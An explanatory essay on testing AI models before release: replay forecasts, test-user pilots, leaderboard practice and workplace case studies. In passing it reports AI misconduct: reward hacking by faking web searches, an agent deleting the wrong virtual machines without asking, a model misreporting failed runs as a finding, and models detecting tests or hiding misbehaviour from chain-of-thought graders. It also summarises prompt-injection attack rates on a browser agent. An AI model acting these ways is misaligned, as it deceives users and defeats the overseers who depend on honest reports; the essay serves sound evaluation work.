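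Across three releases, the forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so a forecast of "no change" would probably correlate well too.

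### The calculator that looked like a search

The largest miss concerned "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in training without doing what the score was meant to reward.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new faults. When the team audited a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, the audit found the behavior, so OpenAI could have caught it before launch. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. Finding one fairly common fault in retrospect doesn't show how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

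For GPT-5.4, simulation forecast 1.7 cases of the behavior per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of about 85%, when the rate actually more than tripled.

The preregistered scoring rule penalizes this kind of mistake severely. For a forecast *p* and a real rate *q*, the penalty per turn is −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]. Over 100,000 turns, the simulation's forecast of 1.7 receives about 73 more penalty points than a perfect forecast would, while the "no change" forecast of 11.0 receives about 17 more.

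The gap might have arisen because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the replay differed from the live service. To separate these causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This replay used the same model and requests as the live service, so any remaining difference from the real rate came from the replay environment. The team also compared it with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4. Both replays used the same model and environment, so the difference between them came from the conversations.

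The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replies with different software from the live service, and it has since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search today may return different results from the same search last month.

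This is encouraging, since a developer can fix its software but can't stop people from changing their habits. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models released a few months apart, so the result doesn't show that requests would stay the same after a release that let people do something new. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, making a forecast right by accident, as when the environment halves a rate and the old requests double it.

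The age of the conversations also matters. The typical fault varied more from week to week while one model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so users were not the only cause of the variation, but the finding suggests sampling the most recent conversations available.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

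Replay should reduce evaluation awareness, because the model is answering a message that a real person wrote. The team checked this with GPT-5.2 by showing separate copies of the model a conversation and asking whether it came from real use or a test. The team also had monitors check the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how it was being graded or overseen.

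| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 27% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The traditional evaluations included programming tasks, competition mathematics and scenarios designed to elicit deception. The copies usually identified them by obvious signs, such as an exam-style question. The 5% of real conversations that the copies misclassified mostly involved homework or people trying out the model.

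Oddly, models were slightly less suspicious that they were being tested in the replayed conversations than in the real ones. A commenter on a forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replay is much harder for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers. The developer usually can't restore all those systems to their earlier state, and giving an untested model access to live ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

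OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. The team tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, the team showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

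OpenAI has used this method for later releases. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and internal monitoring found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking. The agreement between forecast and monitoring is good evidence for the method, although some replayed tasks came from employees already using an early version of the new model.

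OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be chance, but two other findings in the card make it harder to interpret.

Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The June finding that replay and real use were almost the same therefore doesn't carry over to a newer model with simulated tools. OpenAI puts more weight on its realism test, in which the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may detect cues that Sol misses. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, though this doesn't rule out awareness that was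 absent from the written reasoning.

The graders also rely on the chain of thought, where Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour, according to the card. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the graders missing more misbehaviour. The check after release might not expose this, because the same graders would miss the same faults in real conversations.

### Forecasts in system cards

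In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI called its replay system experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, in the GPT-5.6 card, it was comparing simulated rates for both the new and old models, rather than the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real one. This cancels out any bias that affects both models equally. OpenAI forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and that harmful mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the rise did not materially change the model's risk.

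Some of these changes may be noise. OpenAI counted a change as significant at *p* below 0.1 and made no correction for testing many categories. With 20 categories, that threshold would produce about two false alarms if nothing had changed.

More seriously, OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It had changed the replay system so much since April that it considered a fair comparison between the forecasts and the real rates infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old version of the system and running it again after release.

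### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's traffic, because OpenAI doesn't share it. The nearest public equivalent is *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They received free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to share what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through three GPT-5-series models. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When used to predict which of two models would show less of a given fault, the WildChat estimates were right 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not good enough to decide a release.

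*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations contained nothing like it. But 95% of the predictions were only within a factor of about 11 of the real rates, and the errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most connected with agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

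Outsiders also can't usually see a model's raw chain of thought. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. The effect was larger for some faults. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one would expect when the evidence is in the reasoning.

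They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios, so this could mean that everyday faults predict serious ones, but it could also mean that both methods mostly measure general quality. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open and acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

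OpenAI staff wrote both studies of WildChat, and no outside group appears to have replicated the main results. Anyone can replay WildChat, but only the developer knows the real rates needed to check the forecasts. Other companies could run the whole procedure on their own traffic. It would be particularly useful to know whether WildChat, which consists of ChatGPT conversations, predicts their models' behaviour at all.

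### What a replay leaves out

A replay ends after the new model writes one reply, so it can't show whether a flattering answer would have drawn the user into a two-hour conversation. The earlier turns also contain the old model's replies, so replays miss chats that the new model would have steered somewhere strange. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the team's estimates, but those were estimates of average rates, and the chats that embarrassed Microsoft were about 1% of the total. OpenAI tests long mental health conversations separately, with simulated users.

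Replaying past conversations also can't reliably catch rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages, and a sample of a million conversations probably won't include a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily, as the pharmacists could with questions about doses, and then correcting for the oversampling. If a developer samples medical conversations at 20 times their normal frequency, each failure found there counts as a twentieth of a case. Developers still need red teaming to find failures when they don't know in advance which conversations to sample.

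The method also requires past conversations with a similar product. The pharmacy chain from the earlier example has none because its chatbot is new. It could replay questions from its telephone line if its customers have agreed to that, but people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a pharmacist. An established developer has a milder version of this problem whenever a new model can do something the old one couldn't. The only way to collect requests for the new ability is to let some people use the model.

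## Recruiting and running a test-user programme

Developers usually open a new model to their own staff first, then to selected customers or volunteers, and then to a limited number of users in a preview. Each step exposes more people to the model's faults, so the developer should deal with the serious faults found in one step before starting the next.

No standard fixes the size or length of the steps. The pharmacy chain might plan its programme like this (the numbers are invented):

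| | Staff | Selected outsiders | Capped preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | 30 employees who did not build the chatbot, including telephone staff | 60 customers, including people over 70, Portuguese speakers and people who dislike chatbots | 2,000 customers, chosen at random from those who volunteer |
| How long | 2 weeks | 5 weeks, so that most people refill a prescription | 8 weeks, starting with 200 people |
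| What to log | Every conversation and the version of the chatbot | The same, plus what each customer did next | The same, plus complaints, abandoned chats and later calls to a pharmacist |
| How to collect reports | A private form, before any meeting | A private weekly diary, then interviews | A report button, plus questions to a random sample of users |
| Who answers | The head of the project | The chief pharmacist, who can delay the launch | The chief pharmacist, who can also stop the preview |

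Records of faults should include the model version, because developers keep changing the model during testing and nobody can reproduce a fault without knowing which version produced it. They should also include the total number of conversations, since five complaints in 500 conversations is a much higher rate than five in 50,000. Testers who quit may have left because of a fault, so someone should call them to ask why.

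Private reports keep testers' observations independent. If one tester announces in a group chat that the chatbot is rude, others will look for rudeness and may overlook a wrong dose. Four people who report the same fault separately provide much better evidence than one report and three replies agreeing with it. Testers can compare notes once everyone has submitted a first report.

Every report of a serious fault from a test user needs a written answer from a named person, who either fixes the fault, disputes it or accepts the risk and explains why. That person should have the power to delay the release. Otherwise the developer may release the model on the original date despite a long list of known faults.

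### What staff can and cannot test

Employees are easy to recruit, and a company can withdraw a bad version from them within the hour. But their use of a model that acts on the company's own systems can still cause damage. Anthropic therefore carried out an alignment assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it internally. It then drew on casual reports from pilot users and automated monitoring of their sessions.

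Observing a model on real work also helps address evaluation awareness, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic responded to that model's higher evaluation awareness partly by piloting it internally. He doubts that this counts as mitigating the problem. The pilot does provide evidence from outside the tests, but only about the kind of work Anthropic's employees do.

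Developers can end up relying heavily on staff opinion. Anthropic could easily rule out that a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher if it scored below certain benchmark levels, but Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate that work.

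Even if the 16 employees were a random sample, their unanimous answers would be consistent with up to 17% of all employees disagreeing. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. They may well have been right, and they knew the job better than any outsider, but their answers are weak evidence for a decision that the benchmarks could no longer settle.

### Early access to Claude Opus 4.6

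Anthropic also gave a small group of customers access to Opus 4.6 a few days before launching it in February 2026. *Behind the model launch* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how four of them tested it.

Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had experienced lawyers try Opus 4.6 on legal tasks while it ran its own benchmark, BigLaw Bench. The model scored 90.2%, the first Anthropic model to pass 90%, and got full marks on 40% of the tasks. Using both methods is sensible, because the benchmark allows comparison with earlier models and lawyers can notice problems that the scoring misses. However, the one lawyer Anthropic quotes, who found the output "smart and analytical", had run a single query. One query adds very little to the benchmark result, though Anthropic calls the agreement between the two a strong signal.

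The team at bolt.new, whose product builds apps from written instructions, opened a Slack channel for the test and held back early impressions to avoid biasing each other. They combined automated tests of bug fixing, design and other skills with hands-on use. By the end of the first day, they had a shared document of working test apps with specific observations, which colleagues could check for themselves.

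Lovable, another app builder, ran benchmarks while its engineers made apps with the model to get a sense of its strengths and weaknesses. It calls these trials "vibe checks", a term OpenAI also uses for its experts' hands-on testing. Lovable's engineering lead retried a subway-mapping project that earlier models had failed at and found that Opus 4.6 got further.

Shopify's engineers put the model into planning routines they had already built around Claude. This makes the comparison fairer, because the old and new models do the same job in the same setting. One engineer had Opus 4.6 translate a large software library into another programming language and check the result against the library's existing tests. Those tests set a standard in advance, so the assessment depended less on the engineer's enthusiasm.

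The account shows four reasonable ways to test a model in a hurry, but not that the testing changed the model. Anthropic claims that customers' assessments "directly shape" the version it releases but names no change that resulted from them. It also writes that not all the feedback was glowing but describes no specific complaint. Anthropic is writing about its own product and quotes many favourable customer comments, and readers can't tell what it left out.

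The choice of tasks favoured the new model too. All four companies began with their hardest problems, and one bolt.new developer had a bug that the previous model had failed to fix more than five times. Opus 4.6 diagnosed it on the first try. If a model fixes a certain kind of bug 30% of the time, about 17% of those bugs will remain after five attempts (0.7⁵), and the same model will still fix 30% of them on the sixth. Some apparent breakthroughs would therefore occur even if the new model were just the old one renamed. Testers can check for this by running both models again under code names. They should also include tasks that the old model did well, because tasks it failed can't show where the new model is worse.

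Another Shopify engineer asked Opus 4.6 to move something from one page to a different menu and was delighted when it added details that nobody had requested. In safety testing, Anthropic found the same model "at times overly agentic", meaning that it took risky actions without asking permission. Anthropic based that assessment partly on staff use and on an external pilot whose users had opted in. The problem does not appear in the customer account. An enthusiastic tester may praise a habit that is harmless in a menu but would be a fault in a payroll system.

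### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that lets the model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that the model follows them instead of the user's. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic's announcement of August 2025, explains that the company ran the pilot because internal tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice.

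Anthropic had already tested 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 11.2% with them, in a mode where Claude asks for fewer confirmations. For four browser-specific types of attack, tested separately, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

One in nine attacks succeeded, which was too many for a general release, so Anthropic began with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It looked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked high-risk categories such as financial sites and advised all testers to start with sites they trusted.

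In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. Two days earlier, he had predicted that no agentic browser extension could be safe.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record how access grew. The last column shows the attack success rates that Anthropic published at each stage.

| Date | Who had access | Attack success rate |
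|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | |
| 29 September | Everyone on the Max waitlist | |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December | All paying subscribers | |
| August 2026 | General release on paid plans | 0% to 0.3% for the newest models |

Because the tests changed, the last column overstates the improvement in one respect and understates it in another. For the November figures, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each setting. Against an older model, Sonnet 4, the same attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time with the safeguards from the start of the pilot and 2.0% with the improved ones. This comparison is the best evidence of progress, since only the safeguards differed.

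By August 2026 the newest models had a perfect score on an earlier test, so Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that these attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. The company had published a rate of 1.4% for that model when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The success rate depends on which attacks the test includes, and the pilot was meant to find attacks that the test was missing.

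It is hard to tell how well the pilot did this. Anthropic's posts about the wider releases don't describe any attacks that pilot users encountered or give a rate of attacks in real use. They list real-world monitoring, automated attackers and outside red teamers as the three sources for the library of attacks used in training, but how much the pilot contributed is unclear.

The programme's size limited what it could find. If one in 100 of the first 1,000 users encountered an attack, and each attack had an 11.2% chance of succeeding, there was a 30% chance that all ten attacks failed. If only one user in 1,000 encountered an attack, the chance of no successes was 89%. Attackers also had little reason to target a tool with so few users.

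Before the general release, Anthropic trained its models on more attacks and improved the classifiers, which are programs that look for suspicious instructions in web content. It also added a check that compares each of Claude's actions with the user's request before the action runs. This check allows Claude to act without asking the user to approve each step, which the pilot had offered only as an experimental option. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still warns that the risk "is not zero" and says that Claude now asks permission before opening financial sites, which the pilot blocked.

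Asking users for fewer confirmations may reduce safety less than it seems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) points out that people eventually ignore prompts that appear too often. A pilot can measure this by logging how quickly users approve each action and whether they ever refuse one.

Outside security researchers found other weaknesses after the pilot. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of a flaw in how the extension decided which websites to trust on 27 December 2025, nine days after opening the extension to all paying subscribers. Anthropic later released a patch.

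In May 2026 Manifold Security reported two more flaws, which could start tasks or skip permission checks without a genuine request from the user. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, both could still be exploited in July, after eight updates. Anthropic had closed one report because an internal report already covered the broader issue, and had classed the other as informational.

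These faults were in the extension's code and did not depend on the model, so tests of the model's resistance to hidden instructions would have missed them, and ordinary users probably would have too. A pilot of a tool that can act on someone's behalf also needs a conventional security audit, and a fault should not be counted as fixed just because its report has been closed.

### Anonymous previews on comparison sites

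A developer that wants thousands of testers without revealing whose model they are testing can put the model on a public comparison site under a code name. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors enter their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because they don't know whose models they are judging, a brand's reputation can't easily influence them.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, sets out how it tests unreleased models. A model stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable score, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then removes the model and gives the developer the result privately. It also shares conversation data, which may be more useful than the score for finding faults. A vote records only which answer somebody preferred, so it won't show that both answers invented a court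 case.

Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, the probability that a model with score *A* beats one with score *B* is 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed how developers could inflate these scores by testing many variants privately, then publishing the one with the best score without mentioning the others. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

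Publishing only the best score from many variants inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some luck and the highest is usually a lucky one. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer still gets a higher rank by publishing only the better score.

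The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in its detailed discussion. Arena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. Its own simulation produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

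A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. In close contests, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points for *n* votes, or 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6 at 3,000. On average, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants will score about two standard errors too high, which is 22 points at 1,000 votes and 13 at 3,000. That is enough to pass a few rivals but far less than 100 points.

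The variants may also differ in quality, and Arena considers it a benefit if developers learn which one people prefer. That benefit depends on whether visitors to the site want the same things as the model's eventual users. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with real voters. Still, a model can become much better at one style of question without improving much elsewhere, as it did here.

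Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena denied giving large companies special treatment, arguing that any developer could run private tests and that its policy had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, so smaller developers could reasonably have missed that option.

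Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena's 2026 policy does neither, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. This reduces the effect of luck, though the failed variants remain hidden. A developer does no harm by keeping results private if it uses them to find faults, but one that advertises its best score should also disclose how many variants it tried.

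### How testers differ from later users

People who volunteer for early access tend to be experienced and keen. They write clear requests, notice mistakes and try again when an answer is poor. The first users of Claude for Chrome paid $100 or $200 a month for their subscriptions.

Suppose a model leads 2% of experts and 12% of novices into a serious mistake. In a test group that is 90% experts, the overall rate is 3%. If 80% of the public are novices, the public rate is 10%. The developer can correct for this by giving novices' results more weight, but in a group of 100 people, the correction depends on data from only ten novices. Recruiting more novices from the start is better, along with people who would rather not use AI. OpenAI has promised an opt-in alpha phase for some launches, but this would still attract volunteers who want to try new models.

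Commercial ties probably distort public praise more than private reports. A customer that builds its product on Claude wants faults fixed before they reach its own users, so it has good reason to be frank with Anthropic in private. But it also wants to be invited to the next early-access period, and may prefer not to criticise its supplier in public. A developer can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing testers access to the next round whatever they report, and by having someone outside the sales team collect the reports.

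Confidentiality makes the public record even more selective. Testers who have agreed to keep a model secret can't ask outside experts about a strange result and may not be able to publish it after launch. The developer then chooses which reactions people see. To avoid this, the developer could agree beforehand to publish a summary of all serious reports and to lift the confidentiality agreement on launch day.

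A test that lasts a few days mostly captures first impressions. Testers put off ordinary work to try their most difficult problems. An accountant with access from the 10th to the 14th won't use the model to close a month's books. Developers also can't learn in four days whether people stop checking the model's answers after a month of good ones. They can repeat a short test with each version, but returning testers become more skilled and less like new users.

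A short test period also makes rare faults harder to find, because each person uses the model fewer times. A report of no serious problems means little unless the developer also states how many people used the model, how often, and how many of their conversations an expert checked.

### Thirty days for the government

The US government can have much longer early access than customers do. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". Because this period comes before customers' early access, the two together could delay a public launch by more than a month.

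A draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow releases.

Government testers have different aims from customers. The order creates a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to fall under the framework. Officials have a month and secret knowledge of real attacks, so they could find dangerous abilities that Harvey or Shopify would not look for. They are unlikely to discover that a model misreads leases, because the order does not ask them to study ordinary use. Outsiders will also learn less from classified results than from a company's selective blog post.

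The order also lets the government help choose the trusted partners, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access at the government's request to a small group of partners and told officials who was taking part. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis by the advocacy group Center for American Progress, cites an 8 July report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

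That gave the partners about 12 days, longer than the few days Anthropic describes for its customers. But partners chosen to protect power stations and banks will be even less typical of the public than keen software companies, so a developer would still need to recruit ordinary users separately.

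## Writing case studies that can count as evidence

The lawyer who praised Claude Opus 4.6 after a single query offered only an anecdote. A case study doesn't have to take a lawyer much longer, but it requires some decisions before the model produces any output.

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know whether a model can review all of a patient's prescriptions and draft a letter to the doctor about dangerous combinations. Its pharmacists already do this work, so the chain could proceed like this (the details are invented):

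1. Choose the tasks before seeing any output. A manager draws six reviews at random from last month's files and removes the patients' names. Pharmacists who chose after playing with the model would tend to pick cases that made a good story.
2. Write down what counts as acceptable. The letter must mention every combination that the chain classes as serious, invent nothing and need less than five minutes of editing.
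3. Fix the time and the help. The model gets 20 minutes, the chain's reference manual and one round of comments. Without a limit, a keen pharmacist may coach the model until most of the work is the pharmacist's own.
4. Keep every prompt, the model version and all failed attempts. If the fourth attempt succeeded, readers need to know about the other three.
5. Compare the result with what a person delivered. The original pharmacist's letter goes through the same grading, and if the graders reject that too, the standard may be too strict.
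6. Have at least two people grade separately, without knowing who wrote which letter. Putting all the letters in one template helps, because a model's layout can give it away.
7. Record a forecast with a probability and a date, such as a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 a model will pass five of six cases drawn in the same way. "Models will soon manage this" can never turn out to be wrong.

The human work should also be unpublished if possible, so that the model has not met it in training.

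### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published one such case study, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in February 2026. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over to AI models three pieces of work that people at Epoch had already done. He was dissatisfied with benchmarks such as OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of realistic job tasks, because models had matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted.

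Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task to match how he normally used AI. An output passed if he would have used it himself.

Ho asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild the web interface for an economic model of AI automation with more than forty parameters. Claude Code had the academic paper, the original web page and a description of each graph. It quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's, and the site lacked a feature for comparing different settings. Ho could see that the numbers were wrong because he had the original to compare them with, whereas someone unfamiliar with it might have been impressed.

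For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 received the questions and results of a survey about AI progress, along with earlier articles to show the style. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and offered explanations without evidence. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The next versions had graphs and links but also new errors, and he decided he would rather start from scratch.

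The last task, moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and Epoch's website, usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension could not copy the whole text at once, so it read the article screenshot by screenshot. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, needed a second try to start, then copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the post to more than ten thousand subscribers, so anyone repeating this test should use a dummy account.

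| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho could extrapolate a trend for the web interface. The evaluator METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. That length was about six hours and was doubling roughly twice a year, so it would reach about a day by December. A person would need several days to rebuild the interface. Ho had no such trend for writing, so he relied on judgement. He expected AI companies to concentrate on coding, which is more lucrative and easier to measure, so the article got the latest of his forecast dates, although he finds it easier than the interface.

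Ho recorded so much that the study is easy to criticise. He reports, for example, that Atlas copied the text only after two agents had failed several times. But he was the only grader, he knew which work the AI had done, and nobody else can apply his standard of "good enough for me to use". He also chose tasks that he expected to be hard and used different tools for each, so the results don't show how any one model performs. He acknowledges that heavier users might have got better results from the same tools.

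### The larger test at Epoch

Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October, when six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

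The new tests replaced Ho's personal verdict with a rubric, a list of the qualities that Epoch expects in an employee's work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier items.

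GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that shows how serious the missing items can be. In a pilot experiment on other models, it capped their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who checked only that the experiment ran and produced a report would have marked both items as done.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

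Human graders can judge work that has no single right answer. Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. A benchmark with a fixed answer key can detect little of this. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

Several models shared these faults, so the faults are a better explanation for why no model passed than for the 17-point gap. The gap may have more to do with the mix of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject for the previous versions. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall because of a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch's tasks include building data tools but no competition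 mathematics. If the newer versions have similar profiles, two models with equal index scores could easily perform differently at Epoch.

A gap of this size could also be partly due to chance. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, the average difference then has a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points is a little over two standard errors, so Fable 5.2 is probably better at this work, but we can't say by how much.

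No model passed any task, but Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but it also means that the failure rate on the remaining tasks overstates how much of Epoch's work models cannot do.

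### Checking the February forecasts

The autumn rounds partly test two of Ho's forecasts, because interactive data tools resemble his web interface and short research reports resemble his article. No model met the standard in either area, as Ho expected for 2026.

This is only weak evidence that he forecasts well. If the two outcomes are independent, his probabilities implied a 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, chance that neither task would be solved by the end of the year. A forecaster who gave each task an even chance would have put this at 25%. The result favours Ho over that forecaster by a factor of about 3.4, but it barely distinguishes him from someone who thought success impossible. The dates by which he gives success an even chance, from late 2027 onwards, will be a much better test.

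The conditions also changed between the studies. Ho's forecast for the article allowed two rounds of comments, while the autumn models had no help, so a model that failed in October might have passed with comments. Epoch did not include a publishing task, so nobody can score the forecast about publishing. Epoch could avoid both problems by rerunning Ho's three original tasks every six months under the original rules.

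### Collections of successes

Developers publish their own case studies, such as OpenAI's 2025 collection of science experiments with GPT-5 and Google's 2026 set of research cases with Gemini. These show that something is possible. For example, a single correct new proof refutes the claim that models can't produce one, and other researchers can learn from how it was produced.

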